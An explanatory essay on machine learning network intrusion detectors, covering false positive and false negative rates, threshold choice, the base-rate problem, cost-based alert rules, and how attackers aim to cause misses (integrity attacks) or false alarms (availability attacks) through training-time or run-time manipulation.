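# False positives and false negatives as attacker goals against machine learning intrusion detectors

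## What an intrusion detector decides, and its two kinds of error

An intrusion detector is software that watches activity on a computer or a network and labels it hostile or harmless. Early detectors used rules that experts wrote by hand. In *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) recount how the field has moved over roughly the past decade towards rules that a machine learning algorithm derives from recorded data. Both sorts of detector sometimes raise an alarm over something harmless (a false positive) or let something hostile through (a false negative). These errors happen without anyone causing them deliberately, but an attacker can also try to cause either one, and what the attacker has to do depends on which error they want.

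### One connection, from packets to alert

Suppose a computer on the internet opens a connection to a company's web server, exchanges a few dozen packets and disconnects. A sensor at the edge of the company's network records the packets. Software then groups them into a flow, the record of one conversation, by their two addresses, two port numbers (which identify the program at each end) and protocol.

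Feature extraction then turns the flow into a fixed list of numbers. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) lists 30 such features and gives a reason for each. Duration helps separate quick bursts from long-running connections. Lopsided packet counts often point to scanning or flooding, and the gaps between packets differ when a program rather than a person produces the traffic. Designers disagree about which features to include. The detector in *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) uses 40 numbers per flow, 12 of which are only placeholders for missing values. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) starts with about 80 features and removes addresses and ports to avoid "cheating effects", presumably because a model could do well on a test by memorising which machines sent the hostile traffic in the recording.

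Flow features leave out what the two computers sent each other. El Mahdaouy and colleagues attribute this to encryption, privacy rules and the volume of traffic, which make the contents hard to read. The detector judges a connection by its flow features, so two connections with the same numbers get the same verdict, whatever their senders intended. Many attacks on detectors exploit this.

A learned function then maps the list of numbers, *x*, to a single score, *s*(*x*), which is higher for more suspicious inputs. In a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that each vote, the score can be the share of trees voting "hostile". The defender sets a threshold *t*, and the detector raises an alert when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*.

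Depending on the installation, an alert may go to an analyst or trigger an automatic block. *BARS* (Ahmad and Ahmed, 2026) describes a pipeline in which alerts go to a security operations centre, where analysts sort the real ones from the rest. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) lists automatic responses that include ending the connection, blocking the address or user account it came from, and blocking all access to the machine under threat. The guide is still the finalized guidance on the subject from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Administrators can usually switch blocking on or off for each type of alert, according to NIST's summary of the guide, *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007). A false alarm takes up an analyst's time if blocking is off, but if it is on, the system may turn away a legitimate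 customer before anyone has looked at the alert.

### Where the rule comes from

A signature detector compares activity with a list of patterns from known threats. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a signature for an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe", which no longer matches if an attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". This method is very effective against known threats but weak against new ones. People write its rules, so an attacker has no training data to tamper with.

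An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Scarfone and Mell describe a profile in which web traffic takes up 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours; if the share rises well above that, the detector alerts. This approach can catch intrusions nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless activity that is unusual. For example, a monthly maintenance job that moves large files may not run while the profile is being built, and then it sets off an alarm the first time it does. *IDSForge* (2026) adds that existing anomaly detectors define the boundary of "normal" only implicitly, inside an opaque scoring function, and that small perturbations can upset it.

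A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of both classes. Ahmad and Ahmed report that, where labelled intrusions are available, anomaly detectors typically raise more false alarms than supervised ones. But someone has to collect those intrusions and label them correctly, and the supervised detector learns what hostile traffic looks like only from the intrusions that person recorded.

Installations often mix these methods. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) pairs Suricata, a signature engine, with a supervised random forest. Attacks through training data target the learned part, but an attacker who wants to evade the whole installation has to get past both parts.

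### Why detectors keep learning from outsiders

A learned rule goes out of date as companies add services, staff change their habits, administrators rearrange the network, and new kinds of intrusion appear. Researchers call the resulting change in traffic "drift". Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) note in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* that detectors left alone under drift lose accuracy, and that operators therefore retrain them periodically on recent traffic.

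A network detector watches traffic from outside, so anyone who can reach the network can add to the recordings of recent traffic. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) assumes that the defender retrains on some or all of the accumulated data and that the attacker controls part of that data. The attacker's influence depends on who assigns the labels. If analysts carefully label the training data by hand, an attacker can contribute traffic but cannot choose its class. An anomaly detector that treats everything in its training window as normal lacks this protection.

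Some detectors adjust their rule continuously instead of retraining at intervals. Scarfone and Mell warned in 2007 that an intruder can exploit this by starting with small amounts of malicious activity and increasing them slowly enough that the detector's profile treats the activity as normal. The Hybrid-NIDS paper recommends re-evaluation and controlled retraining after a lasting shift in traffic, and advises against automatic learning from unlabelled live traffic. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite earlier work on a malware detector that got worse as it trained on its own unverified labels, and do not suggest that this required an attacker.

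In thirteen replays of real traffic in time order, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found no net harm from always installing the retrained model. Under simulated gradual drift, giving the new model 2,000 training examples per class instead of 512 raised balanced accuracy (the average of the detector's success rates on hostile and on harmless traffic) by between 0.38 and 1.67 percentage points on three benchmarks, mainly by reducing false positives. But they studied drift, and a defender who retrains safely under drift may still be vulnerable to an attacker who carefully chooses the training data.

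### Four outcomes and four rates

Each connection is in fact either hostile or harmless, and the detector labels it one or the other, so there are four possible outcomes. "Positive" means that the detector has labelled something hostile, the convention Barreno and colleagues follow.

| | Detector labels it hostile | Detector labels it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Connection is hostile** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), or miss |
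| **Connection is harmless** | False positive (FP), or false alarm | True negative (TN) |

Four quantities follow from counting the connections in each cell:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless connections that the detector flags.
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of hostile connections that it misses.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are true.
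- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN), the share of all connections that are hostile.

A false positive rate of 0.1% means that the detector flags 0.1% of harmless connections. Most of its alerts can still be false if hostile traffic is rare. Precision, the share of alerts that are true, depends on the base rate of hostile traffic, so a precision figure from a test set cannot simply be applied to a live network. Ahmad and Ahmed point out that published test sets range from mostly harmless to mostly hostile, whereas harmless traffic typically dominates in operation. The two error rates carry over only slightly better. El Mahdaouy and colleagues report that detectors perform substantially worse when tested on traffic that is later than their training data or comes from a different dataset.

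False positives are also easier for operators to identify than false negatives, because each one produces an alert that an analyst can investigate and show to be false. The Hybrid-NIDS paper proposes estimating the false positive rate by watching ordinary traffic for a day or two and checking the alerts. A missed intrusion produces no alert, so to estimate the false negative rate a defender needs hostile traffic from another source, such as staged intrusions or ones discovered by other means. The defender then has to hope that these resemble the intrusions nobody noticed.

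Most published detectors label each flow separately, but an intrusion can spread over many flows and several days. A detector that misses nine flows of an intrusion and flags the tenth has a high false negative rate on those flows, but it may still have detected the intrusion. Counting errors per flow keeps the arithmetic clear but ignores whether the detector caught the intrusion as a whole.

### What the threshold can and cannot do

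The threshold is the simplest control the defender has over the two errors. In an invented example, four harmless connections score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.62, and three hostile ones score 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95. With the threshold at 0.50, the detector catches all three hostile connections and raises one false alarm. At 0.70, it raises no false alarms but misses the hostile connection that scored 0.55. At 0.60, it makes both errors. No threshold prevents both, because one of the harmless connections scores higher than one of the hostile ones.

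In general, if *P* stands for probability over the traffic that the detector sees:

- False positive rate at threshold *t* = *P*(*s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, given that *x* is harmless).
- False negative rate at threshold *t* = *P*(*s*(*x*) < *t*, given that *x* is hostile).

As *t* rises, the false positive rate falls or stays the same, and the false negative rate rises or stays the same. Lowering *t* does the reverse. Scarfone and Mell observe that many organisations accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks, which takes more of their analysts' time.

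The exchange holds for a fixed scoring function. A better function pulls the scores of hostile and harmless traffic further apart, and then both errors can fall together, or one can fall at no cost to the other. Ahmad and Ahmed managed something of the kind by changing which features the detector uses. On test data with more hostile traffic than harmless, their method cut the false positive rate by 15 to 23% compared with the earlier method it refines, with about the same share of intrusions caught. (Some older methods did better still on particular datasets, as they acknowledge.)

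An attacker normally has no access to the threshold but can change a connection's score by changing its features. The attacker can also add examples to the training data, which changes the function that scores all connections. Either method can cause errors that the defender did not allow for when choosing the threshold.

### An intrusion is one thing, an attack on the detector another

Security writers use "attack" for almost anything hostile, which becomes ambiguous when the detector itself is a target. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses "intrusion" for an act that targets a computer system, such as the web server behind the detector, and "attack" for one that targets the learning system. Most of the literature still uses "attack" for both, so "attack on the detector" is a clearer term for any act meant to make the detector err.

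An intrusion and an attack on the detector can each occur without the other. Someone who breaks into a server with a well-known tool and doesn't try to hide it intrudes without attacking the detector, and if the detector misses the break-in, the miss is an ordinary error. Someone who makes harmless traffic look hostile, so that the company's own defenses block it, attacks the detector without breaking into anything. An intruder who disguises a break-in so that it scores below the detector's threshold does both. Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on the detector partly by the harm the attacker intends. Their categories for this, integrity and availability, correspond roughly to misses and false alarms.

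The distinction also affects how to read a false negative rate, because the rate in a product test or a paper usually describes intrusions by people who were not trying to fool that particular detector. Ahmad and Ahmed explicitly assume an adversary who uses known methods, has no access to the detector's training data or parameters, and does not adapt. They justify this assumption by arguing that most of the malicious traffic observed today belongs to known families. That may well be right about most traffic, but it doesn't establish how the detector would perform against someone who had studied it.

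### A worked network

A hypothetical company's network handles 100,000 connections a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile connections and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so its false negative rate is 10% and its false positive rate is 0.1%. The company's analysts can read 120 alerts a day.

The figures are illustrative, describe no real product, and are fairly favorable to the defender. Ahmad and Ahmed's example has 10 million harmless flows a day and a false positive rate of 1%, which produces about 100,000 false alerts daily. The invented network is much quieter, and its detector's false positive rate is one-tenth as high. Its analysts have a fixed amount of time to find the hostile connections, however many alerts they get.

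## The two attacker goals: integrity and availability

A company that puts a detector in front of its servers wants it to block hostile connections and let everyone else through. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues described these aims as two security goals. The integrity goal is to prevent attackers from reaching the system's assets, and the availability goal is to prevent them from interfering with normal operation.

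A false negative violates the integrity goal because it can let a hostile connection reach the server behind the detector. A false positive tends to violate the availability goal because the detector blocks harmless input. Which error an attacker wants depends on the motive. A virus author wants the virus to get past the filter and take control of the machine, whereas an unscrupulous merchant may want the detector to block visits to a competitor's web store as intrusions.

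False positives are less closely tied to availability than false negatives are to integrity, because the link to availability depends on automatic blocking. Barreno and colleagues write that attackers "usually" deny normal operation with false positives, but there are several exceptions.

"Integrity" is also slightly misleading here. In computer security generally, it tends to mean that nobody has tampered with the data. In this literature it means that no intrusion has got past the detector, so an intruder who evades detection and copies a file without changing it has still violated integrity.

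### Which errors count against availability

Barreno and colleagues distinguished the two goals differently in 2006. They already defined an integrity attack as one that gets intrusions classified as normal, but they defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both misses and false alarms, that the system becomes effectively unusable. They called availability the broader class.

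This definition doesn't clearly separate the two goals, because misses alone can make a detector useless. On an ordinary day, the detector in the example network misses one of the ten hostile connections and raises about 100 false alarms. If an intruder disguises all ten connections well enough to pass, the detector misses all of them and raises the same 100 or so false alarms. Total errors rise only from about 101 to about 110, but the detector no longer catches any attacks. Under the 2006 wording, one could argue that this is an availability attack as well as an integrity attack, although no customer has lost access to anything.

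The 2010 paper removed most of the overlap by defining an availability attack as one that causes denial of service, usually through false positives. Some later papers kept the older wording, which counts errors of both kinds. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares three authors with the 2010 paper, gives a definition based on large numbers of both errors, then a few lines later describes an availability violation as harmless input filtered out through false positives. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) still counts both kinds of error. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) instead defines an integrity violation as one that gives the adversary access to the protected service, and an availability violation as one that denies access to legitimate users.

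Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, equate integrity attacks with attempts to raise the false negative rate and availability attacks with attempts to raise the false positive rate. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) use the terms "false negative attack" and "false positive attack". As an example of harm from a false positive attack, the tutorial describes an intrusion detector that responds by deleting important information that posed no threat.

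*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy of the field, also known as AI 100-2, defines the two goals differently. An "availability breakdown" is interference that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system's services. An "integrity violation" is interference that makes the system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce predictions that suit the attacker. Neither definition refers to false positives or false negatives, presumably because the taxonomy covers predictive AI in general, including image classifiers whose labels are not "hostile" and "harmless".

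For intrusion detectors, these definitions can reverse the 2010 classes. The merchant who gets a competitor's customers flagged gets predictions that suit him, so his attack fits the NIST wording for an integrity violation, but Barreno and colleagues use him to illustrate false positives. Conversely, Vassilev and colleagues include under "availability poisoning" an attack on detectors that guard industrial control systems, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that real attacks later go undetected. That is an integrity attack by the 2010 definition, because the attacker wants false negatives.

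The second reversal arises because the two sources treat breadth differently. Vassilev and colleagues classify training-time attacks largely by how many inputs they affect. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, while targeted poisoning violates integrity on a few chosen ones. The 2010 paper classifies breadth separately from the attacker's goal, so an attack that aims to cause false negatives can still be broad.

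The 2010 definition is more useful for intrusion detectors because an attacker needs different means to cause the two errors. From here on, an integrity attack is an attack on the detector that aims to cause false negatives, and an availability attack is one that aims to deny normal use, usually by causing false positives. An attack that causes both errors is classified by the one the attacker wanted.

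### Three axes and eight classes

Barreno and colleagues (2010) classify attacks by influence, security violation and specificity. The attacker's goal is the security violation.

Influence concerns what the attacker can do. A training-time attack (called "causative") changes the learned rule through the training data, while a run-time attack ("exploratory") leaves the rule unchanged and works through the input. Security violation is whether the attack targets integrity or availability. Specificity runs from targeted attacks on one input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs. Barreno and colleagues, who introduced these terms, describe each axis as a spectrum, specificity most of all, but taking two values on each gives eight classes. For an intrusion detector, the classes are roughly as follows.

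| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Training-time, targeted** | Teach the detector to pass one chosen intrusion | Teach it to block one person or service |
| **Training-time, indiscriminate** | Teach it to pass at least one intrusion, whichever that is | Teach it to block so much harmless traffic that it is unusable |
| **Run-time, targeted** | Disguise one chosen intrusion until it passes | Deny normal use to one chosen party, without touching the training |
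| **Run-time, indiscriminate** | Look for any intrusion that passes | Deny normal use to any of a wide range of parties |

The 2010 paper illustrates the classes with an e-mail filter that learns from the words in each message. In its training-time integrity example, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless-looking mail with the same words in another order. A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns that the early messages are harmless, it will pass the later advertisement. The attack is targeted if the spammer wants to get that particular advertisement through, and indiscriminate if any of many variants would do.

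An indiscriminate attack is easier than a targeted one when the goal is integrity, but generally harder when the goal is availability. The integrity attacker can succeed with any single missed intrusion, whereas the availability attacker has to make the detector mishandle a large share of harmless traffic rather than shut out one customer. In the 2006 version of the table, a training-time, indiscriminate integrity attack aims to permit at least one intrusion, while the matching availability attack aims to create enough errors to make the learner unusable.

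"Targeted" has a second meaning that causes confusion. Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, use it for an attack that forces a misclassification into a specific label. They contrast it with a "reliability attack", which maximises errors of any sort to lower people's trust in the system. The distinction is useful for classifiers with many labels, but a detector with two labels has only one wrong answer for each input, so any attack that changes a given verdict is "targeted" in this sense. In the 2010 sense, the same attack might be targeted or indiscriminate, depending on how many inputs it covers.

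Huang and colleagues add a third kind of violation, privacy, in which the attacker uses the learner's responses to infer confidential information. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* gives the example of recovering someone's stored template from a biometric recognition system. Privacy attacks can succeed without causing a wrong decision, so they don't have to produce either false negatives or false positives.

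### The learning game

Barreno and colleagues also express the goals mathematically, as a game between attacker and defender. Each connection *x* has a true label *y*, which is 1 if the connection is hostile and 0 if it is harmless. The trained detector is a function *f* that gives its own label, so that *f*(*x*) = 1 whenever the score *s*(*x*) reaches the threshold. In a run-time attack the game goes like this:

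1. The defender chooses a learning procedure *H*, which turns a set of training data into a detector.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for producing the traffic that the detector will face.
3. The defender draws a training set *X* from a fixed source of data and trains the detector, *f* = *H*(*X*).
4. The attacker's procedure, which may make use of *X* and *f*, determines the distribution of the new traffic, and a set *E* of labelled connections comes from that distribution.
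5. The players add up *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*) over every connection in *E*. The sum is the defender's total cost.

In a training-time attack, the attacker also chooses a procedure in step 2 that influences the source of the training data, and this partly shapes the detector produced in step 3. The rest of the game is the same.

The cost function *C* represents the attacker's goal. It takes the connection, the detector's label and the true label, and returns a number that is positive if the outcome hurts the defender and negative if it helps. In an integrity attack, the high costs are for misses, *C*(*x*, 0, 1), and in an availability attack they are for false alarms, *C*(*x*, 1, 0). Only a few values of *x* carry a high cost in a targeted attack, while many do in an indiscriminate one.

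Whether the disguised intrusions in the example network count as a serious attack depends on the cost function. If it assigns one unit to each miss and zero to every other outcome, the disguise raises the day's total from 1 to 10. If it counts only false alarms, at one unit each, the total is about 100 with or without the disguise. If the attacker cares only about a single connection to the payroll server, only a miss on that connection counts, and the other nine misses add nothing to the total.

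A detector with good average accuracy may still be easy to attack. Learning algorithms minimise a simpler "loss" instead of the true cost, which is hard to compute with. In the 2010 paper's notation, the loss depends only on the true and predicted labels, while the cost also depends on *x*, so a detector trained this way treats a miss on the payroll server like any other miss. Training also usually relies on the assumption that future data will resemble the training data, and an attacker who chooses the traffic in step 4 can deliberately break that assumption.

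The attacker has a cost function too. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues assume that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker to a similar degree, though they note that their arguments do not depend on this. In practice, an attack can harm the defender without benefiting the attacker. A spammer who garbles an advertisement until it passes the filter may find that nobody buys the product. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, describe how Lowd and Meek's early work on attacking spam filters used a cost function to measure this loss, since two messages may both fool the filter but one of them may have given up too much of its original purpose. An availability attack can also fail to benefit the attacker. If the company's detector in the merchant example only sends alerts to analysts, the merchant's false alarms waste the analysts' time but bring him nothing, because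 the competitor's customers still get through.

The game adds up costs one input at a time, so it does not naturally represent an intrusion spread over many connections, or an analyst who can read only 120 alerts a day. Barreno and colleagues also consider a repeated version, in which both players learn from earlier rounds and try to minimise their accumulated cost. That version is closer to a detector that the defender retrains on recent traffic.

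### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose an attacker sends the network in the worked example 1,000 real but trivial intrusions in one day, such as probes for a weakness that its servers don't have. If the detector catches 90% of them, it raises 900 extra true alerts. The analysts now face about 1,009 alerts and can read only 120. If they pick at random, they will read about one of the nine that matter. The detector's false positive rate has not changed, and its precision has risen sharply, so this is an attack on the analysts' capacity rather than an availability attack on the detector.

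That verdict depends on calling the probes hostile. Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner can get true labels, perhaps by having people classify the data by hand or by watching what each input does to a test system. The two methods may well disagree about a probe that cannot succeed, because an analyst would call it hostile but the test system would be unharmed. An intrusion is a hostile act whether or not it works, which favours the analyst's answer. But if the detector flags junk that resembles an intrusion and attempts nothing, the alert is a false positive, and a flood of such junk is an availability attack.

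One of the 2010 paper's examples of a run-time availability attack involves no misclassification. A spammer sends out a large campaign with the victim's address as the supposed sender. The victim then receives thousands of bounce messages, holiday replies and angry complaints, and can no longer find ordinary mail among them. None of those messages is spam, so a perfect spam filter would deliver every one. The game could cover this case by assigning a high cost to correct labels, *C*(*x*, 0, 0), but then the cost would no longer measure the filter's mistakes. It seems better to call this a denial of service against the mailbox, not the filter. Barreno and colleagues partly concede this when they remark that almost any denial-of-service attack would fit the class. They also report that run-time availability attacks on the learning component itself were uncommon, and suspect that attackers without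 control over the training had more effective ways to cause denial of service.

Slow image analysis is harder to classify. Some spam filters examine pictures for advertisements, which takes far longer than examining text, so an attacker can delay everyone's mail by sending many messages with pictures. Vassilev and colleagues would count this as an attack on availability, because their definition requires timely access and they list "energy-latency attacks", which increase a model's computing time and energy use, as a type of availability attack. The detector's own processing does cause the harm, but as long as every message eventually gets its correct label, the attacker has caused neither a miss nor a false alarm. That changes if the mail server stops waiting for the filter. A server that delivers unexamined messages after a timeout will let spam through, and one that rejects them will turn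 away legitimate mail. An attacker who relies on either rule is attacking the detector, seeking misses in the first case and denial of normal use in the second.

In another of the 2010 paper's scenarios, the system blocks any machine that sends an intrusion, and the attacker sends intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate machine. Flagging the intrusion is a true positive, because it really is hostile. But the block then rejects the legitimate machine's harmless connections. These rejections are false positives of the blocking rule, even though the learned function never scored the connections. This is an availability attack, and anyone who measures only the learned function's error rate will overlook it.

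Sometimes an attacker wants false alarms because of how people will respond to them. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that an availability attack might force an administrator to disable the detector, and Huang and colleagues describe a user who turns off an overzealous spam filter and then sees the spammer's advertisements. Although the final aim is access, as in an integrity attack, classing this as an availability attack with a further purpose makes clear that the attacker causes false alarms and then depends on a person's decision. In the repeated game, the attacker benefits from false alarms in the early rounds and from unhindered intrusions later.

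An integrity attack on a detector can also help an attacker harm the availability of a service. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who tampers with a network detector's training so that it misses a later flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline. The flood harms the service's availability, but the attack on the detector is an integrity attack because it aims to cause a false negative.

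### "Red herring" means two opposite things

The term "red herring attack" is used for two attacks that differ in the attacker's goal and in when they happen. Newsome and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for a training-time attack in which the attacker plants irrelevant features in the hostile training examples, then leaves them out of the real intrusion so that the detector misses it. Barreno and colleagues accordingly list it as an integrity attack. Kloft and Laskov use the term for sending junk data that causes false alarms, which they class as a run-time availability attack. A defence recommended against "red herrings" may therefore do nothing about the other kind.

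## What each error costs the defender

The harm an attacker does by causing a miss or a false alarm depends on the consequences of that error for the defender and on how many such errors the detector already makes. Hostile connections are rare, so most alarms from even an accurate detector are false before anyone attacks the detector itself.

### Why most alerts are false

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, contrary to what people had previously thought. The longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses a medical test to explain the problem. Suppose the test is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. In a city of a million, 100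 people are sick and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 healthy people also test positive, so someone with a positive result has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy means judging such a result without considering how rare the disease is.

The same calculation works for a detector. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of hostile connections that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, Bayes' rule gives:

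*P*(hostile, given an alert) = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The result is the detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are true. In the example network, *b* is 0.0001, *d* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.001, so the precision is about 0.083. The detector raises 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones a day.

An alert from this detector is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that a connection is hostile by *d*/*f*, which is 900. But the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so they rise only to about 1 to 11.

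Catching all ten hostile connections would raise the share of true alerts only from 8% to 9%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise it to 15%. For half the alerts to be true, the detector could raise only 9 false alarms a day, a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one-eleventh of its current rate.

Axelsson's own example is a small installation with a few tens of workstations. It produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, two of them hostile, and calculated how many alerts would be true:

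| Share of intrusions caught | False positive rate | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

The last row corresponds to about 100 false alarms a day, which one security officer might just manage to read. Axelsson thought that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off.

The absence of an alert is almost always correct, but this isn't very reassuring because 99.99% of connections in the example network are harmless. Even a detector that never raised an alert would be right 99.99% of the time.

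Axelsson acknowledged that his base rates were subjective and that he had partly avoided the question of what to count when one intrusion spreads over many records. In the test results available at the time, all the anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high for his requirement, while some signature detectors came close to meeting it. That comparison is 25 years old, but his base-rate arithmetic still applies wherever intrusions are rare.

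### What a miss costs, and what a false alarm costs

When a detector misses an intrusion, the defender loses whatever the intruder steals or damages before someone notices. This loss tends to grow with time, because the intruder can move to other machines, and investigators later have to check every machine the intruder might have reached. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, notes that attackers have moved from office networks into industrial equipment, where recovery can take days or weeks.

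The cost of a single miss is hard to estimate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of $4.88 million per data breach from a 2024 report by IBM, which sells security products. But a missed connection may not lead to a breach. If one miss in a hundred did, the expected cost of a miss would be about $49,000.

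A false alarm first takes up the time of whoever reads it. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, assumes a reading time of ten minutes per alert and calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, since the alerts would take 750 hours, or about 94 eight-hour shifts. On the same assumption, the example network's 109 daily alerts would take about 18 hours. At $60 an hour, each false alarm would cost $10.

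False alarms also erode trust in the detector. Lecture notes from UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore the system. The company then misses more intrusions, including some that the detector correctly flagged. Axelsson could find no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an ordinary electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and less likely to react. An attacker who doesn't want to wait for such a period can deliberately flood the analysts' queue with false alarms.

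With automatic blocking, a false alarm can also cost the company business:

| | An analyst reads the alert first | The system blocks automatically |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff time** | A few minutes to read and dismiss the alert | The same, plus time to deal with the complaint and lift the block |
| **Business** | No direct loss | A lost order or an interrupted service |
| **Who notices** | The security team | Customers and other departments |
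| **If it keeps happening** | Analysts skim or suppress alerts | Managers turn blocking off |

The loss can extend beyond the connection that caused the alarm. If the system blocks an internet address, everyone who shares that address, possibly a whole office, loses access.

Blocking also makes a true alert more valuable, because it stops the intrusion without waiting for a person. Lemon (2025) reports in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* that 40% of organisations typically respond to a confirmed threat within minutes, 38% within hours and only 3% within seconds. Even so, the share with fully automated response fell from 16% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, with another 66% having automated part of their response. Lemon suggests that the decline probably reflects caution about false positives and their effect on business. That is plausible, but the survey's percentages suggest it had only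 about 300 respondents, so a three-point change could easily be chance.

### When a connection is worth flagging

These costs determine how suspicious a connection should be before the detector flags it. Let *p* be the probability that the connection is hostile, given all the data available to the detector. Let *C*_FP be the cost of a false alarm and *C*_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

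- Flagging the connection costs (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP on average, because the defender pays only if it was harmless.
- Passing it costs *p* × *C*_FN on average, because the defender pays only if it was hostile.

Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP < *p* × *C*_FN. Rearranging gives the rule:

Flag when *p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

Correct decisions also cost something in practice. An analyst has to read a true alert too, and the intruder may have done some damage by then. If a true alert costs *C*_TP, then *C*_FN − *C*_TP replaces *C*_FN in the rule. This raises the threshold, because catching the intrusion saves less.

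Suppose a miss costs $50,000 and a false alarm costs $10 of an analyst's time. An analyst should then look at any connection whose probability of being hostile is above 10 / 50,010, or about 1 in 5,000. If the detector blocks traffic instead and each false alarm costs $500, the threshold is about fifty times higher, at 500 / 50,500, or about 1 in 100.

This changes which detector setting is best. Suppose the company could lower its alert threshold until the detector caught all ten hostile connections, but the false positive rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%:

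| | Present setting | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per day | 1 | 0 |
| False alarms per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Daily cost at $10 per false alarm | $51,000 | $10,000 |
| Daily cost at $500 per false alarm | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The lower threshold seems well worth its cost if people read the alerts, but far too costly if the system blocks whatever triggers them. Both thresholds produce mostly false alerts, so low precision alone doesn't mean a detector is set badly. Without a detector, the company would lose $500,000 a day to the ten intrusions.

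The $10,000 figure is too optimistic because the lower threshold produces 1,010 alerts a day and the company's analysts can read only 120. If they choose which to read at random, they find about one of the ten intrusions, and the other nine or so cost the company around $440,000. The price of $10 assumes that the company can always buy another ten minutes of an analyst's time. When there are more alerts than the analysts can read, a false alarm also takes up time they could have spent on a true one.

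The rule also needs a real probability, and a detector's score often isn't one. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless connections gives a new connection a 99% chance of being hostile. Even if that score is exactly right for a half-hostile mixture, it corresponds to a probability of about 0.98% on the example network, where the odds that a connection is hostile start at 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1. That is just below the threshold for blocking.

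A defender weighing *C*_FP and *C*_FN need not settle on a fixed response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are a small share of users, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

### Why the rule fails against someone who chooses the errors

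The rule minimises the average cost over traffic that resembles past traffic. On such traffic, each connection it passes has an expected loss of at most about $10, which is 0.0002 times $50,000. An attacker can push the expected loss above this limit by changing either the probability or the cost.

The detector bases *p* on earlier connections with the same features. Suppose connections that look like a nightly backup have almost always been harmless, so the detector gives them a *p* of one in a million. An intruder who shapes a break-in to have the same features gets the same *p*, although the connection is certainly hostile. The detector's *p* implies an expected loss of a few cents on that connection, but the actual expected loss is $50,000. The detector calculates correctly from its statistics about backups, but the intruder has made those statistics out of date.

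Average costs are misleading in a similar way. The $50,000 is an average over all misses, many of which do little harm, but an attacker who can hide only one connection will use it where it does the most damage. Suppose a miss on the payroll server costs $1 million. The correct threshold for that server is about 0.00001, a tenth of the base rate, so analysts should look at even an average connection to it. A detector with a single threshold of 0.0002 would not flag most connections to that server.

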